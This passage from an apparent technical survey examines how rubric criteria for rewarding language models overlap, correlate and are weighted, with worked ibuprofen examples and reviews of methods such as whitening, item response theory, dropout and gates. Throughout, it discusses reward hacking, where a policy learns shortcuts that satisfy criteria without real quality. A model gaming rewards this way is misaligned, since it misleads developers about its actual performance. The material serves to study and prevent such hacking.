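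Their basic point holds despite these objections. A correlation is an average over all the responses, so a criterion can agree with the others most of the time and still matter when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero for data integrity on 22 responses but zero for format on only 11, so at least 11 of its reports contained fabricated or seriously wrong data but received a nonzero format score from the expert. A rubric that used format as a proxy for data integrity would miss these errors.

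### Halo effects

Sunkavalli measured halo effects in the twelve models that graded Brazilian practice essays. Each model gave five sub-scores for different writing skills. Someone who argues well often writes good sentences too, so the sub-scores would correlate even without a halo effect. To account for this, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the skill's difficulty, then calculated the correlations between the prediction errors. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the grading models.

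It is unclear whether this is worse than human grading. Trained raters of English essays averaged 0.15 on the same statistic, but they had graded different essays on different skills from the language models, so the models' apparently greater tendency to halo effects may reflect those differences. Sunkavalli then had the models grade two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed everyone's scores together.

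| Essay set | Median language model | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No model had a higher value than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. However, the same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 in the first analysis. Their scores were the same in both analyses, so the statistic depends heavily on which graders are included. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved.

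Grading each skill in a separate call had a clearer effect. Across six of the cheaper models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. If the remaining correlation is all error, this raises the effective number of criteria from 2.2 to 3.0. Some halo probably remains because the model still reads the whole essay each time. The method also takes five calls to produce five sub-scores, instead of one.

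Halo effects matter particularly in rubric training because they vary between answers to the same prompt, so they don't cancel out of the advantage as a grader's severity does. They also let the policy raise its score on many criteria at once. Answer 3 fails A, B and C, which are worth 12 points together. If a more polished style led the grader to wrongly credit each of them 20% of the time, the style would add 2.4 points on average, more than the answer gets for meeting D.

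### What remains after overall quality

If shared quality fully explains the correlation between two criteria, they should be unrelated among equally good answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tested this with a method from standardised testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z_i$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

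$$P_{ij} = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier. Once quality is known, the model assumes, the verdict on one criterion gives no further information about another.

To check the assumption, Yazdani and colleagues fitted the model separately to each prompt, using the rubric verdicts on 48 answers. The prompts came from four collections, two in science, one in medicine and one covering several fields. GPT-5.5 judged each criterion in a separate request. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between pairs of criteria, which measures how much knowing one verdict helps predict the other. The fitted quality explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of this mutual information, depending on the collection.

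Repeated requirements account for some of the rest. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 18.5% agreed more than the model could explain, compared with 11.2% expected by chance. Among the pairs with the least similar wording, 3.7% did, the same as expected by chance. But the similarity measure only compares words, so it would probably miss near-duplicates such as D and E, which have almost no words in common.

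The model estimates quality from the verdicts alone, so the estimate has no independent confirmation. If the grader favours polished answers, or if longer answers meet more criteria of every kind, the estimate includes those effects too. The results show that a single factor explains most of the dependence between verdicts, but that factor could partly be length or a halo effect.

Yazdani and colleagues also found much weaker correlations than those in the consulting benchmark, with an average between 0.04 and 0.12 for a pair of criteria. This makes sense, because their criteria are narrower and they compared answers to the same prompt, whereas the consulting figures pool different tasks and agents. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so the lower figures are more relevant to training. With ten criteria and an average correlation of 0.09, the effective number would be 5.5 even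 if all the correlation were error.

### Indicators or components?

Whether criteria should correlate depends on what the rubric is for. Yazdani and colleagues designed their method for rubrics whose criteria all indicate a single quality. For example, "easy to follow", "well organised" and "free of unexplained jargon" could all indicate clarity. A clear answer should tend to meet all three, so if one didn't correlate with the others, a developer would have reason to doubt that criterion. Removing one of the three would make the measurement noisier, but the rubric would still measure clarity.

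Most of the ibuprofen criteria are instead components, meaning that each covers a separate part of a good answer. The reader needs to know about the kidneys, blood pressure and a safer painkiller. These criteria don't have to correlate. Removing the kidney criterion changes what the rubric measures, no matter how accurately the grader judges the others.

The distinction also affects what a weight should mean. Yazdani and colleagues write that a criterion's points specify how much it should count, while their model estimates how much its verdict reveals about the shared quality. Giving more influence to the informative criteria is sensible for indicators but could be dangerous for components. For example, criterion F, which penalises advice to exceed the label dose, may be unrelated to everything else in the rubric and still matter most to the patient.

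In a test on real rubrics, Yazdani and colleagues split each rubric's criteria randomly in half and ranked the answers in a training group by the points from each half. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.12 to 0.27. At 0.27, ignoring ties, the halves agree on which of two answers is better about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This agreement would be poor for a set of indicators but is less surprising for components, since an answer can contain half of the required facts and lack the rest. Noisy verdicts and short rubrics would also lower the agreement.

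The choice between the two readings is often implicit. *Many Voices, One Reward* has a language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. The method deletes exact duplicates but keeps similar criteria, because agreement between roles may show that a requirement is important. Agreement between five people writing independently would be good evidence of this, but here one model plays all five roles, so the agreement may only reflect what that model usually writes.

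Repeating a requirement also makes it harder to remove. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves criteria out during training, and it can drop similar ones together because a copy of the requirement would otherwise often stay active. Merging D and E into one criterion with an explicit weight would at least make clear how much the requirement counts.

### Correlations that break under training

Suppose a developer finds that two criteria nearly always agree on a sample of answers and deletes the one that is more expensive to grade. This may be reasonable for evaluating the current policy, but training changes the policy, and the criteria may then stop agreeing.

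*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that starting policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of other vehicles. A high average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as the self-driving cars drive roughly as people do. When trained to maximise average speed, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This kept motorway traffic moving freely and raised the average speed, but left the drivers on the ramps stuck.

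Similarly, suppose a rubric for medical answers rewards telling the reader to see a pharmacist, but the developer leaves out a criterion for explaining which symptoms need urgent care because the two usually appear together. In 100 answers from the untrained policy, the counts for these two features might be as follows:

| | Explains urgent symptoms | Doesn't explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pharmacist | 40 | 5 |
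| Doesn't mention a pharmacist | 5 | 50 |

The correlation between mentioning a pharmacist and explaining the urgent symptoms is 0.80. Training first eliminates the answers that don't mention a pharmacist. Of the 45 that remain, 40 explain the urgent symptoms, so the share of answers that explain them rises from 45% to 89%, and leaving that criterion out of the rubric looks harmless.

But a bare mention of the pharmacist is shorter, which leaves room for another fact that earns points, so answers with only this mention score slightly higher and become more common. At first, there is one such answer for every eight with a full explanation. If this ratio doubles six times, there are eight for every full explanation, and only 11% of answers explain the urgent symptoms. Every answer still meets the pharmacist criterion, so that feature no longer varies and the correlation has become undefined.

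The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues may be a real example of correlated criteria causing a problem. After training, the policy included required safety disclaimers far more often, but the panel that graded without a rubric rated its safety slightly lower than before.

#### How far can a correlation be trusted?

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much the true reward can suffer. Measure both gains in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards, and let $r$ be the correlation under that policy. Then

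$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. For a model that writes one answer to each prompt, we divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy. $\chi^2$ is the average of this ratio over the new policy's answers, minus 1.

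Suppose the proxy is normally distributed, its correlation with true quality is 0.8, and training makes the policy write only the answers with the highest proxy scores. The next table compares the guarantee with the outcome if quality kept rising linearly with the proxy.

| Answers the policy still writes | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the relation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.64 |
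| Best tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 | +1.40 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | −4.13 | +2.13 |

A correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement under mild selection, but under strong selection the result could be a large gain or a large loss. This is because the correlation mostly describes ordinary answers, and by the last row the policy writes only answers that used to be rare.

In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it without restraint pushed the true reward below its starting level. In one, they trained a language model on a small learned reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Optimising without restraint lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the score rose from the same start to 16.81 or 16.94, depending on the type of penalty. These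 gains were small, and neither reward model is a substitute for human judgment.

The cause of a correlation suggests whether it will last. D and E should stay correlated during training because the same sentence satisfies both. Correlations that come from the policy's habits are the least likely to last, since training can change those habits directly. Correlations that come from a shared quality fall in between, lasting until the policy finds a way to meet one criterion without the knowledge or care that used to produce both.

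An ordinary weighted sum encourages such shortcuts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observes that each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a policy can earn reward by meeting the easy criteria instead of the hard one that matters. Before training, meeting the easy criteria may have been a good sign that an answer met the hard one too.

Many criteria's correlations can't be measured from a sample of answers collected before training, because every answer gets the same verdict. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 80% of criteria got the same verdict on every answer in a group. Criterion F, for example, has no measurable correlation with anything as long as no answer recommends exceeding the label dose, so a developer who prunes the rubric by its statistics would have no reason to keep it.

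## How should overlapping criteria be weighted and combined?

Anyone who reads the ibuprofen rubric can see that criteria D and E reward the same advice and delete one. But nobody will read tens of thousands of rubrics that closely, and most overlaps are less obvious, so researchers have looked for rules that a program can apply. These rules conflict, partly because they have different aims. Some are meant to correct double credit, while others leave the double credit in place and are meant to stop the policy from exploiting it.

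*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when every criterion has the same weight, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria give repeated credit for the same property. In one of its examples, the worse answer scores higher because the criteria about style outweigh the criterion on factual correctness.

### Deleting repeated criteria

Shen and colleagues have a language model remove any new criterion that largely repeats an existing one. *Many Voices, One Reward* removes only exact duplicates, so it would keep both D and E. If agreement between its five roles shows that a requirement is important, merging criteria gives that requirement too little weight. The paper adds that a model merging criteria must judge which ones are redundant, and its mistakes end up in the rubric.

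The paper also tested the alternative of having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell for every model tested, by 5 to 15 points on RewardBench-2 and 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench.

This is good evidence against that particular merging step, but weak evidence that repeated criteria are more important. The step also removed conflicting criteria, and those may have been useful. In addition, a shorter rubric produces more ties, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie between a good and a bad answer as an error because it requires every good answer to score above every bad one. A better test would merge the overlapping criteria but add up their weights, to show whether accuracy fell because of the lost weight or the merging itself.

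### Weights that allow for correlation

Shen and colleagues' method, RRD, can keep correlated criteria and reduce their weights instead of deleting them. The argument for its weights starts with two answers being compared, where each criterion votes for one of them. Let $Y$ be +1 if the first answer is really better and −1 if the second is. Criterion $k$'s vote averages $\mu_k Y$, where $\mu_k$ measures how much better the criterion does than guessing. The rest of the vote is noise, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across criteria.

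With weights $w$, the total vote is $(w\cdot\mu)\,Y$ plus noise with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The rubric picks the wrong answer when the noise outweighs $w\cdot\mu$. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with variance $V$, then the chance that it falls below $-a$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 V/2-\lambda a}$ for any positive $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda = a/V$ makes this bound as small as possible, which gives

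$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

The best weights therefore maximise the ratio $(w\cdot\mu)^2/(w^\top\Sigma w)$. To find them, rewrite $w\cdot\mu$ as the product of $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu$. For vectors of given lengths, this product is largest when they point in the same direction, so the ideal weights are

$$w^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

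Calculating these requires the edges, and estimating the edges requires pairs of answers with known preferences, which a training set usually lacks. Shen and colleagues therefore use a substitute. They transform the criteria's scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening, and then give the transformed scores equal weights. In terms of the original criteria, the weights are

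$$w_{\text{WU}} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and WU stands for "whitened uniform".

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal edges, each with a noise variance of 1. The noise on two of them has a correlation of 0.9, and the noise on the third is independent. The last column gives the ratio in units of the squared edge.

| Weights | Each of the pair | Third criterion | Pair's share | Ratio |
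|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1.88 |
| Whitened uniform | 0.73 | 1 | 59% | 2.00 |
| Ideal | 0.53 | 1 | 51% | 2.05 |
| Equal, one of the pair deleted | 1 and 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |

Whitening corrects about half of the double credit and does no better here than deleting one of the two correlated criteria. The differences between the ratios are small. If each criterion's edge equals the standard deviation of its noise and the noise is normally distributed, the wrong answer scores higher 8.5% of the time with equal weights and 7.6% with the ideal weights.

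#### What whitening assumes

Whitened weights are ideal only if the edges are equal after the transformation. In the example, each of the correlated criteria would need an edge 38% larger than the third's. The paper's appendix proves that the weights give the best worst-case result, assuming that the transformed edges are never negative and that nothing distinguishes one from another in advance. This guarantee is weak, because with $m$ criteria the ratio could still be as low as $1/m$ of the ideal, or 5% for a rubric of twenty.

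A bigger problem is that the derivation uses the covariance of the noise, but without labels a developer can only measure the verdicts' total covariance, which includes real differences in quality. Suppose the pair's correlation of 0.9 comes entirely from quality, and the third criterion has almost nothing to do with quality. The third criterion's ideal weight would then be close to zero, but whitening would raise its share from 33% to 41%.

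The formula also fails for D and E because their verdicts were identical on all four answers, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Using the formula requires first merging the two criteria or adjusting the matrix. With twenty criteria and only eight answers to a single prompt, the matrix never has an inverse, so the estimate needs more data.

Even with labels, the ideal weights would not be safe for training, because they can be negative. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and edges of 1 and 0.8, the ideal weights are in the ratio 0.28 to −0.10. The weaker criterion gets a negative weight because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the stronger one. This helps when comparing fixed answers, but a policy trained with these weights would learn to avoid meeting the weaker criterion, even though it is a sensible requirement.

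#### How well it works

Shen and colleagues compared whitened weights with equal weights and with weights that a language model assigned. GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers in JudgeBench and PPE. The last two columns show the scores of policies trained with each kind of weight.

| Weights | JudgeBench | PPE | BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% |
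| Model-assigned | 72.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| Whitened uniform | 73.3% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 71.1% |

Whitening scored highest in every comparison, including with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge. Its lead over model-assigned weights on JudgeBench is about three of 350 pairs, but its 1.1-point lead on PPE is more convincing because PPE has over 10,000 pairs. Whitening also lost less accuracy when rubrics grew longer. When RRD kept generating criteria until the filters had rejected 20 instead of 15, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights.

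Model-assigned weights worked better than equal weights for judging pairs of responses but worse for training. Shen and colleagues expect such weights to work only when one criterion clearly dominates and the model can recognise it.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, uses the model from standardised testing in which each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. It asks what level of quality would best explain an answer's verdicts, and uses that estimate as the reward:

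$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \ln p(g_{ij}\mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for answer $i$, and the probability of meeting the criterion is $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$. The last term pulls the estimate towards average quality, more strongly when $\sigma_z$ is small. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty $b_j$ and discrimination $a_j$ from the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update the network during training.

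Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and every discrimination and $\sigma_z$ equals 1. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25, though a plain count would give both two out of three. The estimates differ because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a problem in an otherwise good answer than failing a hard one.

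Breaking ties this way can give GRPO a signal when summing the criteria gives none. Among pairs of answers that met the same number of criteria, the method separated 83% in medicine and 39% in science with all discriminations set to 1.

A criterion is also most informative about answers close to its difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, a verdict carries almost five times as much information about an answer at that level as about an answer two units away. So no fixed set of points can be the most informative for both weak and strong answers, and the method can save money by grading only the criteria that are most informative about the current answers.

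#### A gain of 1.7 points

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four collections of prompts, using either this reward or the ordinary rubric score. Models trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard criteria in medicine and science. With only half of the criteria graded during training, this reward came within 0.1 points of the ordinary score with all criteria graded.

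Each condition had a single training run, so the confidence intervals cover the choice of prompts but not differences between runs, which could easily be as large as 1.7 points. The measure counts every criterion equally, which may also favour the new method, Rubric Response Theory. Ordinary training rewards a model according to the points the rubric assigns to each criterion, so the model will miss two minor criteria to meet one important one. Rubric Response Theory does not use those points.

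Another result casts doubt on the explanation for the gain. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. When they compared answers on the same criterion, the full model did no better than a simple average of the other verdicts. GRPO also depends on comparisons between answers. The full model did better only when the test also ranked different criteria against each other. Even in that test, setting all discriminations to 1 lowered its score only from 79.5 to 79.4.

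The model doesn't remove double credit either. It assumes local independence, meaning that only quality links the verdicts, but D and E break this assumption because one sentence satisfies both. The formula would treat them as two separate pieces of evidence, so the estimate of quality would lean towards whatever the rubric repeats.

### Weights that follow the answers

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that when a grader returns a score for each criterion, a criterion's influence on training depends on both its weight and the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the grader gives an average of 0.7 for criterion A when an answer mentions the kidney risk and 0.5 when it doesn't. A is worth five points, so mentioning the risk adds only one point on average. If the gap for D is 0.9, meeting it adds 1.8 of its two points,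 so asking a pharmacist counts for more than the kidney warning.

Yes-or-no verdicts always have a gap of 1, but a criterion still has no influence when every answer meets it. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which shifts weight during training towards the criteria on which the policy's current answers differ. The original human weights remain the standard for evaluation. Yazdani and colleagues describe another method, DIVA, which weights each criterion's scores by their variance across answers.

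*RuACT* (2026), a paper on criteria that give no training signal, uses a simple version of POW3R for comparison. If a share $p$ of the answers in a group meet a criterion, it multiplies the weight by

$$1 + 2p(1-p)$$

The multiplier is 1.5 when the answers split evenly and 1 when they all get the same verdict.

*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents, instead weights each requirement according to its completion gap, $1-p$, so requirements that the policy rarely meets count most.

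A further approach changes the normalisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider training with several rewards at once, such as one for correctness and one for format. GRPO adds the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Suppose a group has two answers, and one beats the other by a point on correctness while they tie on format. The advantages are +1 and −1. If it wins by a point on both, the advantages are still +1 and −1, although the difference is twice as large. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before combining them, which would give +2 and −2 in the second case. (DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would also tell the two cases apart.)

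The table shows how much each rule would multiply a criterion's weight in a group of sixteen answers if a developer applied *GDPO*'s normalisation to individual criteria.

| Answers meeting the criterion | Variance rule | Completion gap | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 15 of 16 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 4.1 |

The rules treat rare verdicts in nearly opposite ways. Suppose one answer in sixteen fails criterion F because it recommends exceeding the label dose, and the other fifteen pass. The completion gap almost removes the penalty, and the variance rule reduces F's weight relative to an evenly split criterion. Separate normalisation instead doubles F's weight relative to such a criterion. This is right if the answer really recommends an overdose, but if the grader failed it by mistake, the effect of that mistake also doubles.

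None of these rules detects overlap, because each handles one criterion at a time. D and E get the same verdicts and therefore the same multiplier. In the ibuprofen group, the variance rule leaves their share of the total weight at exactly 20%.

#### Evidence for and against

*GDPO* reports that, in five runs of training a small Qwen model to use tools, its method consistently reached higher rewards for both correctness and format than GRPO. However, these two rewards measure quite different things, unlike the overlapping criteria in a rubric. The comparison also uses the same rewards that training optimised, so it doesn't show whether separate normalisation prevents reward hacking.

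*Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R on its medical rubrics, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent grader. Late in training, the POW3R run averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and had more criteria that the training grader credited but Sonnet rejected. The paper suggests that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible, since a new trick that only some answers use produces the variation that POW3R selects for.

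The difference is only 1.2 points, based on single runs, and the best scores during training were almost the same, at 31.0% and 31.2%. Two people who worked on POW3R, including Tyagi, also worked on *Rubric Dropout*, so the comparison at least involved people familiar with the method.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* instead randomly leaves out a fraction $f$ of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only on some steps. The grader still judges the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

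All the answers in a group must be graded on the same reduced rubric. Otherwise, answer 1 to the ibuprofen question might be graded on only C, D and E and earn 4 of 7 points, while answer 2 is graded on A, C and F and earns 12 of 12. Answer 2 would look far better just because its criteria were easier. When the rubric is shared, the total available points are the same for every answer, so the total cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

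#### What the noise does

Dropout doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $i$, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. The answer's total deviation from the group's average is then $u_i = \sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the deviation has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

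The factor $1-f$ applies to every answer, so only the variance matters. Answer 2 is one point below average. When half of the criteria are dropped, its advantage has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so it often changes sign. Answer 1 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so training reinforces it more consistently. The paper suggests that noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but it offers this intuition as motivation rather than as an established mechanism.

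Dropout therefore also leaves the double credit for D and E in place, so over many steps professional advice still counts twice as much as a single criterion.

#### Dropping similar criteria together

Repetition weakens dropout too. If $r$ criteria repeat a requirement and each drops out independently, the requirement disappears only with probability $f^r$ and survives with probability $1-f^r$. At 50% dropout, at least one of D and E would remain on 75% of steps, and with three copies the figure would be 88%. (The real method drops a fixed number of criteria. Removing three of the six ibuprofen criteria would remove both D and E only 20% of the time.)

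Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and drops each group as a unit, so on about half of the steps the policy gets no reward for the requirement those criteria share. To estimate how much difference grouping could make, the paper applied both independent and grouped dropout to verdicts from an earlier science run. For each dropped criterion, it found the strongest correlation with any criterion still in the rubric. This correlation averaged 0.41 with independent dropout and 0.07 with grouped dropout. But these groups were based on the verdicts, while the training runs grouped criteria by their text, so the result is closer to a best case.

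#### Results

The table shows Sonnet's average scores between steps 400 and 600, for independent dropout. The tests were HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
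| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy gained about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The 4-billion-parameter policy had the largest gain in medicine, 3 points. In most cases, the training grader also gave fewer credits that Sonnet rejected. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's score by half a point, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

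Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores after their peak. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak was only 0.3 points higher with 50% dropout than without it, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout. But finding the peak requires a better grader than the one used in training, and dropout still helps when training continues past it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

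Block Dropout scored higher than independent dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes, with fewer wrong credits. This consistency is encouraging because most settings had only one run each. But at the same nominal rate, Block Dropout also removes more of the variation in reward, about 30% compared with 20% in the test on earlier verdicts. This may explain some of its advantage, although the paper reports that which criteria drop out together still matters when both methods remove the same amount of variation.

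### Criteria that other points can't offset

All the methods so far let an answer make up for a serious failure by doing well elsewhere. When answer 1 also recommended exceeding the label dose, it lost four points but kept an advantage of +0.39. A gate prevents this by setting the score to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times \prod_{k\,\in\,\text{essential}} g_k$$

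Here $g_k$ is 1 if the answer passes the criterion and 0 if it fails. With F as a gate, the four answers score 0, 12, 8 and 15 points. Answer 1's advantage drops to −1.55, so training now strongly discourages it.

A large weight can have the same effect as a gate. In this group, any weight above 5.3 on F would push answer 1 below the average. To guarantee that an answer recommending an overdose scores below one that doesn't, the weight must exceed the 16 points available from the other criteria. A large weight still scores a good answer with one fatal error above a bad answer with the same error, while a gate gives both zero.

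This makes gates a poor choice for requirements that the policy rarely meets. If the kidney warning were a gate and only one answer in ten included it, 43% of groups of eight answers would have none that passed, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

Gates also magnify the grader's mistakes. If an answer has to pass three gates and the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, about 14% of perfect answers score zero. If the grader wrongly passes an answer, the gate has no effect. The best gates are conditions that a program can check. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, gives zero to any code that fails to run or render. A grader then scores the rest against the rubric.

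### Matching the method to the rubric

If the criteria all indicate one quality, such as clarity, it makes sense to let the verdicts determine how much each criterion counts. Whitening and Rubric Response Theory are both designed for this case. A developer could choose whitening if the main worry is that some criteria repeat others, and Rubric Response Theory if the criteria differ a lot in difficulty or if grading all of them costs too much. Combining the two methods isn't straightforward, because duplicate criteria violate the assumption behind Rubric Response Theory.

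Most of the ibuprofen criteria are components, and statistics are a poor guide to weighting components. If the policy tends to mention the kidneys and blood pressure together, whitening reduces the weight of both warnings, although the patient needs each of them. Here it is better to keep the weights that people chose and merge criteria only when the same sentence would satisfy both. The weight of the merged criterion should be a deliberate choice. Merging D and E into one criterion worth four points changes nothing for the four answers, while making it worth two has the same effect as deleting E. Four points may be better if several experts asked for the advice independently.

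Weighting rules that depend on the policy's current answers can also help with components, as long as evaluation still uses the original weights. They shouldn't control criteria like F, which may look unimportant only because the policy hasn't broken the rule yet. If the grader can judge such a criterion reliably, it works better as a gate or with a very large weight. It should also be exempt from dropout, because at a rate of 50%, F would be missing from half of the steps, and an answer that recommended an overdose could earn full marks on those steps.

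Dropout works with either kind of rubric because it doesn't depend on what the weights mean. It is meant to make tricks harder to learn, so a developer would still need to correct double credit separately.

No choice of weights can make up for a missing criterion. This rubric has no criterion for the warning about taking ibuprofen while dehydrated, so there is no verdict for whitening to correlate with others, for Rubric Response Theory to use as evidence, or for a gate to check. Adding the warning to an answer therefore doesn't change its score under any method described here.

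## How can a rubric be tested before training?

A developer could find the missing dehydration warning and most of the ibuprofen rubric's other faults before training. Some tests only require people to read the criteria. Others involve changing an answer in a known way and checking whether the score responds as it should. The most expensive tests need experts to judge answers without seeing the rubric. Running the tests in this order makes sense because the cheaper ones catch faults that would otherwise waste the experts' time.

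### Why agreement between graders is not enough

Developers often run several graders and treat disagreement as a sign that the rubric is unclear. Suppose graders disagree about criterion A because some accept "ibuprofen can be hard on your organs" as a mention of the kidney risk. Changing the criterion to "contains the word 'kidney'" would make the graders agree, but an answer claiming that ibuprofen is safe for the kidneys would then get five points.

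*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clearer wording brings graders' scores closer to human ratings. Han and Kim split existing rubrics into single requirements and had five models from three companies apply each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the requirements that caused the most disagreement, using the graders' explanations but no human ratings. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other requirements. The table shows the results on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

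| Rubric | Agreement between graders (Krippendorff's α) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed requirements rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other requirements rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the graders agree more with one another but not with the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small change in either direction is still possible. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items.

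Han and Kim point out that a model rewriting an ambiguous requirement has to pick one reading, with no way to tell which one the experts meant. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then having people decide what those criteria should mean.

Agreement between graders is some evidence of validity, since a criterion they can't apply consistently is unlikely to measure much. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) removes criteria on which graders are rarely unanimous, which raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on the JudgmentBench benchmark. But removing criteria also means the rubric covers less of the task, and the higher figure presumably describes only the criteria that remain. The graders also marked criteria as met in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people, and removing criteria didn't fully correct this shared leniency.

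### Does each criterion belong?

The content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975, measures whether experts think a criterion is essential to the task. If $n_k$ of $N$ experts call criterion $k$ essential, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}_k = \frac{n_k - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is +1 when all the experts call the criterion essential, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when none do. If four of five experts call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = +0.6. The next table applies the ratio to the ibuprofen rubric, with invented votes. The last column gives the score of an answer that fails only the criterion in that row.

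| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | Ratio | Score after failing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Kidney risk | 5 | 5 of 5 | +1.0 | 0.75 |
| B. Blood pressure | 4 | 4 of 5 | +0.6 | 0.80 |
| C. Paracetamol | 3 | 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.85 |
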